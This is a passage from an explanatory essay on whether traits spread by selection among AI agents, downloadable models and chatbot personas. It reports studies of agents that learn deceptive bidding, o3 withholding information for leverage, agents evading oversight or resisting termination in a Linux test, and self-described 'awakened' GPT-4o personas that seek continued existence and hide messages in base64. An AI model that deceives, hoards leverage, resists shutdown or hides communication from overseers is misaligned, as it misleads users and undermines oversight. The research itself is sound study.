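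The researchers measured how each type did against the others, then calculated which types would spread if those with above-average payoffs grew. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin meant for them. Plain payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mix and eliminated both other types.

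Transparency did not guarantee cooperation, partly because a cooperative rule can be hard to write. Copying the opponent's last move works well in the prisoner's dilemma, but an equivalent rule for the Coin Game has to deal with positions and timing. The programs also made less use of their opponents' code after the first round of submissions, as agents came to rely on what they had learned from earlier games. Some deceptive agents also wrote code meant to mislead a reader, so inspecting a program did not always reveal its purpose.

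Enforceable agreements may support cooperation better than visibility does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation among six language models: repeated play, reputation, a mediator that acts for those who delegate to it, and contracts that attach payments to actions. Without any of these, the models consistently defected in single games. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when agents' partners varied, which suggests that direct retaliation may be less reliable in a diverse population.

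When Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection for higher payoffs under these arrangements, cooperation became more common. Competition can therefore strengthen constrained behaviour if the rules already make that behaviour profitable. But the experiment kept the arrangements fixed, so no agent could gain by weakening them.

Changes in behaviour over generations need not come from selection. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. The half that earned the most survived each generation and advised newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each model may simply have tended to write more cooperative strategies, or less cooperative ones, each generation, which would belong to the transmission term. *Evolving Deception*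 (2026) describes a related drift in agents that competed for contracts and revised their own strategies after each attempt. They became more deceptive even where honest bids could still succeed.

### Why selfish play is weaker than power-seeking

An agent that defects in these games gets a larger payoff under rules it cannot change. It cannot copy itself, buy more computing power, disable its punishers, or carry its winnings into the next match. Only the researchers' update rule copies agents. Power-seeking involves gaining these abilities, so the spread of selfish strategies is only indirect evidence that power-seeking would spread.

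A power-seeking lineage could be harder to stop than a merely selfish one because it could use its resources to weaken the punishment it faces. In the punishment model, an aggressive lineage with 10% of the population has a net advantage of 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07, so it shrinks. If it halved the punishment, by hiding evidence or making its exclusion harmful to others, its advantage would become 0.065 and it would grow. Real power-seeking would also carry risks that aren't in the games, since a system caught trying to disable its overseers might face much harsher treatment than one that took an unfair share.

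In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), agents could share information without losing anything, but OpenAI's o3 often withheld it. Across the runs, o3's private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate". Withholding information to gain influence over others is somewhat closer to power-seeking than keeping a payoff is, although the influence here lasted only as long as the task.

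Cooperative winners are not necessarily safe either. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested mostly justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, and cooperated because the arrangements rewarded it. A power-seeking lineage could cooperate for the same reason while it was weak, then stop once it no longer needed its partners. In a tournament with fixed rules, it would appear cooperative throughout.

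The traits in these tournaments may also be unstable. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. The five models they tested still changed how often they cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. A lineage selected for its behaviour at one scale might therefore behave differently at another, which would weaken the heredity that any takeover requires.

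## A market experiment in which language-model agents evolved

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published a market experiment in which the agents could not reason about selection. Nobody told them that they were in a market, what it paid for or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory and never learned whether their answers were right. In game tournaments such as those of Willis and colleagues, by contrast, models knew the rules and payoffs when they wrote their strategies, so their reasoning could shape the outcome as much as selection did.

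### Two markets and a neutral condition

Each run had 20 agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. A run lasted 25 rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. Every agent answers the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).
2. The market adds to or subtracts from each agent's balance, which starts at 1,000 units.
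3. Any agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population.
4. A new agent takes its place. Claude creates the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of a parent, drawn at random from the five most profitable survivors.

Both markets paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. An agent made money in the accuracy market only if it got more than 80% of answers right, and in the token market only if it averaged fewer than 100 tokens per answer. The average agent started with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer. In either market it lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

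Rewriting could also change the population by itself. If Claude tends to make prompts more careful each time it rewrites them, agents will become more accurate even when nothing favours accuracy. The neutral condition measured this bias. It had no payments or bankruptcies, and each round the researchers removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Prompts still varied and were passed to successors, but no prompt made an agent more likely to survive or be copied. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

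### What evolved

| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) | Share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

All the founding prompts were variations on one two-sentence instruction. By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

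Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may favour careful prompts. Rewriting may account for up to half of the 57-point improvement in the accuracy market. Without the neutral condition, selection would have seemed to explain all of it. The true fraction due to rewriting is probably less than half, because the neutral condition replaced agents almost three times as often as the accuracy market did. In the token market, selection worked against any such bias. Accuracy there ended 57 points below the neutral condition, a gap about twice as large as the drop from the token market's own starting point. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute every change to selection except the increase in token use in the accuracy market.

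Each founding agent's lineage began with 5% of the population. In the neutral condition, chance alone raised the largest lineage to 32% on average. The token market replaced agents at the same rate, but its largest lineage reached 93%, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. Part of this difference is due to the rule that only the five most profitable agents could be parents, which would narrow the population somewhat even if profits were random.

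The accuracy market kept more lineages because it soon stopped removing agents. It replaced about 19 agents per run, compared with about 50 in the token market. At 94% accuracy, the average agent earned 70 units a round and was safe from bankruptcy. In the token market, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection had not finished.

### Correlated traits

The token market did not penalise wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed. In biology, correlated traits are characteristics that change together because they share a cause. Soubki and colleagues give the example of silver foxes, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

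Token use and accuracy were linked among the agents because both depended on written working. The researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through a problem only in text that counted towards its tokens, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than the markets.

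The covariance in the Price equation's selection term shows how one trait moves the other. Suppose that fitness (w) changes by b for each extra token (x) and depends on nothing else. The covariance between fitness and accuracy (y) is then

Cov(w, y) = b · Cov(x, y)

In the token market, b was negative because long answers bankrupted agents. The covariance between tokens and accuracy was positive, so its product with b was negative and accuracy fell. If tokens and accuracy had been uncorrelated, the product would have been zero and selection would not have changed accuracy.

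*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a more extreme case among tiny language models that write out the code and data for training their successors. In one run, Hintze selected parents only by how fast they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Traits that Hintze did not select for could also drift. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its survival, and 26 of them picked up copying errors within 300 steps.

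### What power-seeking would need in order to spread this way

The parallel claim about power-seeking is that agents that deliver better results also tend to seek power, so power-seeking spreads even though customers pay only for results. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this claim. Their agents could only submit numbers, and had no resources to acquire or overseers to evade.

The claim requires both heritable differences in power-seeking and a positive correlation between power-seeking and whatever customers pay for. Any direct penalty on power-seeking must also be too weak to cancel the indirect advantage from that correlation. If fitness rises by b for each standard deviation of performance and falls by c for each standard deviation of power-seeking, and the two traits have a correlation of r, then selection on power-seeking is proportional to b·r − c. At the correlation of 0.82 that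 Pilgrim and colleagues found for tokens and accuracy, the penalty would have to be 82% as strong as the reward for performance to cancel the advantage, compared with 30% at a correlation of 0.3.

The correlation can also depend on the environment. For example, the habit of following a user's hints spread in some of the training runs by Soubki and colleagues, but not in those where the hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among the four options.

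Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. In the market experiment, that would mean fining errors and charging for tokens together, which Pilgrim and colleagues mention as a possible follow-up. If tokens cost a tenth of a unit each, the average final agent from the accuracy market would earn about 26 units a round, while the one from the token market would lose 366. Power-seeking would be harder to penalize because it is harder to measure than errors in arithmetic, which anyone can check.

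In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure power-seeking in seven models that administered a Linux computer. They counted a model as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. After they corrected for an AI judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it often began the next task in its queue without waiting for instructions, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking.

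Of the five models with reported completion rates, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks and had the highest power-seeking rates. The claim depends on this correlation, but the evidence for it is very weak, because their power-seeking rates of 1.0% and 1.5% amount to about four and six tasks out of 400 each.

The behaviour of individual models suggests that persistence may raise both performance and power-seeking, much as written working raised both token use and accuracy. When Azarm and colleagues threatened to terminate agents that passed fewer than 70% of their tests, Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it was trying to stay above the threshold. The researchers classed this as self-preservation, but it also gets more work done, which many customers would welcome. Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, showed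 no power-seeking and completed at most 43% of its tasks.

### Agents that adapt to win customers

Some experiments study deception and disinformation, which are closer to dangerous traits than arithmetic is. In *Evolving Deception*, pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and each agent had a private profile of its true skills, costs and delivery times. One client, for example, wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet the terms. GPT-4o played the client and compared the bids with the profiles to find false claims. After one session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

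The researchers tested six models with prompts that did not mention deception. After the rewrite, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of turns containing deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. GPT-5 had the largest gain in wins, from 6% to 48%, while its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%. Even before any agent had adapted, 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model, contained at least one false claim.

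The gains in win rate are also hard to interpret. Before adaptation, the first bidder won about 6% of contracts on average and the second about 2%. The client apparently rejected both bidders most of the time, even though it had instructions to name a winner. Agents may have learned mainly how to get a bid accepted at all, rather than how to beat a rival.

In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after receiving advice to compete honestly, although about 40% of its turns still contained deception. But deceptive strategies worked better in unfamiliar scenarios. Across nine new scenarios, Qwen won all its contracts with its deceptive strategy and 67% with the strategy it developed under honest guidance. If this pattern holds generally, deception would have an advantage in markets where customers and tasks vary widely.

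El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their prompts. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write the more popular version. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the models' writing for harmful content.

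| Harmful content | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

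Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases, but most of the increases were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The trained models also became only modestly more popular, beating their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but were hardly more persuasive, so the false claims may not have been what won customers over.

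Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons. The harmful side effects were less consistent. El and Zou repeated the training with a simulated audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

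Neither study relied on selection between lineages. Each bidding agent rewrote its own instructions, and each of El and Zou's models had a single successor per training run, so no lineage displaced another. In the Price equation, these changes belong to the transmission term. The studies also had no counterpart to the neutral condition, such as models trained on randomly chosen versions of their own text. An experiment that removed bankrupt bidders, whether honest or deceptive, and copied the survivors would show whether deception also spreads by selection.

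### Limits of the market experiment

Pilgrim and colleagues used one base model and one kind of task. If a model could multiply large numbers without writing out its working, its accuracy would not correlate with the number of tokens it used, and charging for tokens would do little harm.

The researchers also made selection strong by setting a fine five times as large as the payment, allowing only the most profitable agents to be copied, and adjusting the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Few real customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. But most real systems do charge for tokens or limit them, and customers cannot or do not check every answer, so a slower loss of quality is plausible where checking is difficult. The experiment does not show how fast that loss would be.

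The researchers did not vary how diverse the agents were. Every run began with 20 variations on one prompt, all using the same model, so the results do not show whether a more diverse population would have evolved faster. Researchers could test this by starting some runs with nearly identical prompts and others with very different prompts or base models, then comparing how quickly an unpriced trait changes.

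## Families of downloadable AI models

Pilgrim and colleagues knew the parent of every agent in their market, but all the agents ran on one model. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, has far more variety but much less complete records of which models were derived from which. Developers publish a model's weights, other people download and modify them, and some publish the result. By 2026 the site hosted more than three million models, most of them derived from a few originals (Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*).

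### Family resemblance

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the links that developers record between a modified model and its source. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantised, meaning compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, yet the tree reaches 147 models over five generations. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

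The researchers measured inheritance by comparing text about the models, not their weights or behaviour. They treated each model's metadata, which includes labels for its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They scored how much two models' metadata overlapped, counting rare terms more heavily. Pairs of fine-tuned models from the same family overlapped much more than random pairs. Comparing the models' descriptive pages, called model cards, showed the same general pattern.

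However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed 10% of its parent's labels at random, it would share 90% of its labels with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling, because the two siblings would mostly have changed different labels. If every child made the same changes, it would still share 90% with the parent but would share 100% with its siblings. Fine-tuning therefore seems to push models in a common direction.

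Demand could produce that direction, for instance if most developers want an English-language chatbot. Software could also produce it. The cards of about 30% of derived models include a notice that the card was generated automatically, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tools add this notice. Two developers who used the same tool could end up with similar labels on models that behave quite differently.

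Some evidence suggests that models in the same family also behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares successive models on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta's models produced unsafe text less than 0.12% of the time, and their rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. Alibaba's Qwen models consistently refused less. The comparison included too few generations for the differences between families to be statistically significant. Each family also consisted of one company's own releases, so the comparison does not establish how well a trait survives when outsiders modify the weights.

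### Licences and documentation

A licence is a constraint that a developer imposes on a model's users. Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models had different licences. At that rate, fewer than half of all lines of descent would keep the same licence for five generations. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more open ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms. Gemma's descendants often have the MIT licence, which contains neither condition.

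Some of these changes may breach the original licence. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers feel more pressure to be open than to obey upstream terms, although some may have picked a familiar licence without reading the original. A child's model card was also about half as long as its parent's, so each round of modification tends to leave users with less information about the model's limits and risks.

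Comparing parent models with their children measures the transmission term of the Price equation. Measuring the selection term would have required checking whether models with looser licences have more children. The drift towards looser licences therefore isn't evidence that models with looser licences outcompete others, but it does mean that an imposed constraint can wear away without competition.

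Counting models can also mislead about what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights licences by downloads and finds a shift in the other direction, from open-use licences to licences with acceptable-use policies. A few very popular models with such policies could outweigh thousands of relicensed variants that hardly anyone downloads. Models two or more rounds of modification away from an original account for only 7% of downloads.

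### Merging and training on other models' outputs

Laufer and colleagues left out merges, which combine the weights of two or more models, because a merged model has several parents and does not fit on a tree. Gilestro, a biologist, treats merging as equivalent to sexual reproduction. If two useful traits arise in separate lineages that never mix, the lineages compete and one of the traits may disappear. A merge can put both into one successor. Gilestro trained three copies of a small model on different kinds of puzzle. Merged models got 65% of all the questions right, compared with 59% for the best specialist.

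The usual way to merge models is to average their weights, which dilutes any change found in only one parent. With four parents, such a change keeps a quarter of its strength. On harder tasks, averaging scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%.

Dilution would slow selection for power-seeking, but it would also reduce the hedging benefit. If models merge in random pairs and each merged model's power-seeking score is the average of its parents' scores, the variance in scores halves every generation. In the earlier example with three lineages, the selection term would fall from 0.032 to 0.016 after one generation if the slope stayed the same. But the lineages would also become more alike in other ways, including their flaws. In real networks, averaging two sets of weights doesn't average the behaviour.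 Developers can also make several merges and keep the one with the highest score, which could preserve a trait that averaging alone would dilute.

Merging is unlikely to blend every lineage into one, because some models merge badly. Gilestro trained pairs of models to answer the same ambiguous questions in opposite ways. On those questions, the merged models scored between 2% and 16%, while each parent scored 23% to 25% when graded by the convention it had learned. Models that had trained for a long time on unrelated tasks still merged well.

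Repeated merging could be even more damaging. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, each learning a new skill per generation. Lineages that had to merge every generation ended with 27% accuracy, compared with 80% for those that never merged. Lineages that could skip a merge when it lowered their score finished at 79%, and they skipped merges more and more often.

Traits can also spread when developers train one model on another's outputs. Rare traits tend to disappear by chance in this process, because each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's outputs. Gilestro measures variety as the probability that two random samples from a model differ. If each generation trains on n samples, variety shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. With 200 samples, about 39% of it is lost after 100 generations. An image generator that trained repeatedly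 on its own drawings of digits went from 30 kinds of digit to one in 15 generations.

Adding real data can stop the loss of variety. In Gilestro's model, adding m real samples per generation keeps variety at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data, as long as m is small compared with n. One real sample per generation keeps two-thirds of the variety, and ten keep 95%. Preserving rare traits takes many more real samples. If a trait appears in one real sample in 10,000, adding 10,000 real samples per generation gives it only a 63% chance of appearing among them in any given generation.

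This calculation concerns variety within a model, while hedging depends on differences between models. Isolated lineages could become less alike as each loses different things by chance, but lineages that train on the same rival's outputs would probably become more alike.

Some developers may already train their models on other companies' outputs without permission. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic has complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Chinese company Moonshot did not respond to questions about allegations that it trained on rivals' outputs.

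A model that learns from a rival with safety restrictions does not necessarily acquire those restrictions. British and American government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind leading US models at exploiting software flaws but helped with such work without objecting. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on rivals' outputs may explain the weakness. If so, one possible reason is that a model which refuses to write attack code gives its imitators few examples to learn from. K3 would then have missed those examples without learning to refuse.

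### Whether versions without safeguards spread faster

Many people publish versions of downloadable models with the safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original releases of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Together they are roughly 0.4% of the three million models on the site. The average of 2.4 copies per original does not show that removing safeguards leads to more copying, because there is no matching figure for models that kept them.

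The supply of variants and their use grew at different times. New originals rose from about 89 to 338 a month after November 2025. New applications that use these models started increasing earlier, in mid-2025, from about 30 a month in 2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the growth in applications to easier access, not to the number of variants. Of the 1,643 applications it found, 30% used a single model family.

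Download figures can also mislead. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 25 of which had more than a million downloads. But the most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards, so its popularity is not evidence that people prefer models whose safeguards have been removed.

A more direct comparison comes from *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), which lists monthly downloads in September 2024 for several members of the Llama family:

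| Model | Toxic outputs | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base model | 9.3% | 881,362 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | 6.3% | 627,494 |
| Llama 2 7B, "uncensored" chat version | 10.0% | 1,257 |
| Llama 2 7B, another outside fine-tune | 6.0% | 640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 7.8% | 503,576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruction-following version | 4.1% | 3,870,859 |

Meta's chat version had about 500 times as many downloads as the uncensored version. In the Llama 3.1 family, the version Meta trained to follow instructions was less toxic than the base model and nearly eight times as popular. These figures are evidence against the idea that less constrained versions have already displaced more constrained ones in the same family.

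Download counts are weak evidence of which versions were growing faster. A variant with 1,257 downloads would need to double nine times relative to Meta's version to catch up, so it could be growing much faster and still look negligible. Meta's name also attracts users regardless of what the model is like. Of the two fine-tunes by outsiders, the uncensored one had twice as many downloads, but one pair is far too small a sample to reveal a preference. Download counts also miss copies on other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

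A proper test would follow matched pairs of models, with and without safeguards, from the same starting date. The pairs could be compared by their "relative fitness". *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) estimates this from the growth in a model's number of fine-tuned descendants, using a method adapted from a model of how scientific papers gather citations. If versions without safeguards had higher relative fitness than their matched partners, selection would favour them even while they remained rare.

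Even a small, stable share can do harm. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse once the weights were public. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

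The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The child model was still more than twice as good at hacking as its parent, because further training had raised the skill much more than the developer's constraint lowered it.

Despite the constraint, K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026, with a score of 337, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available proprietary model, scored 368. A lineage can therefore give up a dangerous skill without losing its competitive position. However, there is no index score for the uncut version, so it is unknown how much the constraint lowered K3.1 Pro's score.

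A model can also outscore another and be downloaded far less. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, solved 56% of tasks on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 43% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had a month after its own release.

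Most customers may not care whether a model can break into computers, in which case this constraint would lose the developer few sales. Those who do care have alternatives. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leads open-weight models on a separate index of hacking ability, described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A developer that limits its models' hacking ability can therefore succeed in the general market while other lineages meet the demand for hacking tools.

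Hacking skill and willingness to answer harmful requests do not measure power-seeking. A model that never refuses a request may still acquire nothing beyond what the task needs, while one that refuses to write malware might resist being shut down. To measure selection for power-seeking in these families, researchers would have to run parent models and their variants as agents, in tests like those of Azarm and colleagues, and then count the descendants of each. Even then, the result would describe breeder selection, not which traits spread under open selection.

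## AI personas that spread through their users

A persona, the character a chatbot takes on in conversation, can spread without anyone copying or modifying model weights, because a page of text may be enough to make another chatbot take on the same character. Any user can copy that text, and no company decides which versions circulate. Personas may therefore come closer to open selection than the downloadable models on Hugging Face, which spread when developers copy and modify their weights.

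### The cycle that Lopez described

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, reported that from about April 2025 many ChatGPT users had met strikingly similar personas in long conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. These "Spiral Personas" claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. The cases tended to go through five stages, although the order and timing varied:

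1. **Awakening (April).** A user announces that a chatbot has "awakened". In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed, which is a short prompt for bringing out such a persona.
2. **Dyad (May).** The user and the persona appear on Reddit as a pair, which they call a dyad. The user posts the persona's manifestos, and AI-written text replaces the account's earlier interests.
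3. **Project (June).** The dyad writes and tests new seeds. It may also make a spore, which is a store of information about one particular persona that lets a user recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Other projects include forums, campaigns for AI rights, and essays intended for the training data of future models.
4. **Exchange (July).** Users carry messages between two personas, often adding nothing of their own. One pair of chatbots switched to base64, a text encoding that people cannot read without converting it.
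5. **Recovery (August).** Many users return to their old interests, and activity falls after OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August.

The personas made some requests that resemble power-seeking, such as for continued existence, legal rights and ways to communicate that people cannot follow. But Lopez found their plans for replacing civilisation silly, and the base64 messages included commitments to non-violence.

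Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or thousands of Reddit accounts. In the discussion under the post, she counted 115 recorded cases and guessed that the true number lay between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She estimated that 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so even 20,000 cases would be about one in 9,500 daily users. The search could find only people who posted in public, so it missed private relationships with personas and everyone who tried a seed and lost interest. Without a count of the people who saw a seed, nobody can calculate how contagious the seeds were.

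### Whether some personas spread because of their traits

These personas show two of Lewontin's three conditions for selection, variation and heredity. They vary in tone, the relationship they form with the user, and the projects they propose. Their heredity is imperfect. Users can copy a seed word for word, but when Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, only about half produced a persona of the right kind. Messages made of symbols preserved even less. When Lopez asked five models to interpret one, three gave loosely similar readings, one found no meaning in it, and one gave an unrelated reading.

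The remaining condition is that some versions leave more copies than others, but it is not obvious what counts as a copy. One user can paste a seed into a hundred forums without anybody trying it. The dyad is probably a better unit, because one dyad leads to another only if somebody finds the text, uses it and starts posting in turn. R is the average number of new dyads each dyad leads to.

The surge of cases in April 2025 is not enough to determine R. Suppose that GPT-4o produces 1,000 Spiral Personas without any seed and that R is 0.5. Those 1,000 dyads lead to 500 more, then 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. Half of these cases come from copying, but the personas would still die out if GPT-4o stopped producing them without a seed. If R were above 1, they could keep spreading through copying alone.

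Selection requires some versions to have a higher R than others because of their traits, so an R above 1 would not by itself establish it. Selection can also act on a population that is dying out. Suppose that seeds containing a request to repost them have an R of 0.8, other seeds have an R of 0.6, and both start out equally common. After five generations, the population has shrunk by four-fifths, and seeds with the request make up 81% of it.

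Lopez did not trace which seeds led to which dyads, so we cannot tell from her cases whether such differences existed. Users also rewrote their seeds after testing them. Any improvement from rewriting counts toward the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term.

The removal of GPT-4o in August was a poor natural experiment in cutting off the supply of new personas. OpenAI restored the model within days, and Lopez still found new cases after the removal. GPT-5, which replaced it, was also less likely to validate delusions, so the change probably reduced both R and the supply.

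### Other explanations for the similarity

The best-supported alternative is that most of the cases came from one model, GPT-4o, which was unusually sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with its users). Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and before ChatGPT gained a memory of past chats on 10 April. GPT-4o was also almost the only model that produced Spiral Personas unprompted. However, other models could sustain a persona that had started on GPT-4o, and one case seems to have involved only DeepSeek.

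Similar training could explain why the personas sounded alike. Lopez thought their main themes had arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that other people had published "their" insights. An experiment by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, supports this. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to write texts that would spread from one AI agent to another, and then to keep rewriting the ones that spread best. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of newly written texts and 99% of those that had gone through selection. Talk of resonance and echoes fell from 29% to 22%, and predictions of a great convergence fell from 50% to 14%.

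Selection contributed little to the mystical style, which most of the other models the researchers tested also produced. Two personas that both write about echoes may therefore have arisen independently. But some texts, especially harmful ones, spread less well after the researchers removed the mystical themes, so the style may help texts spread once it exists.

Users' own interests also played a part. According to Lopez, the people most likely to be affected had used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. The few personas that opposed "Spiralism" seemed to mirror their users. One reader objected that Lopez's word "parasitic" ignores what users believe. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a suffering mind has an ordinary, altruistic reason to help it.

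This objection explains why people post, but it is compatible with selection. If claims of suffering make people repost a text, those claims raise its fitness. Users' interests are an alternative to selection only if each user brings the content into the chat and nobody else picks it up.

Finally, some seeds may have become common by chance, as some prompts did in the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment. A seed might have become popular because someone posted it early in a busy forum. There is good evidence that people copied personas and that GPT-4o produced most of them, but selection among different versions is only a plausible guess.

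### What parasitology predicts

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) explores what the comparison with parasites would imply. Douglas treats the pattern of information that spreads through both people and models as the parasite, and the persona as more like a symptom. A persona might sincerely favour peaceful cooperation while belonging to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms its users, so checking personas for bad intentions would not be enough.

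Biological parasites face a trade-off. Taking more from a host can help a parasite reproduce, but a host that dies too soon cannot pass it on. How much harm pays off depends on the route of transmission, and Douglas applies this to four routes for personas:

| Route | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Posts by the user to other people | Higher, because the user only has to stay well enough to post |
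| Text that enters the training data of later models | Potentially highest, because the user matters only until the upload |
| Messages from one AI to another | Unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

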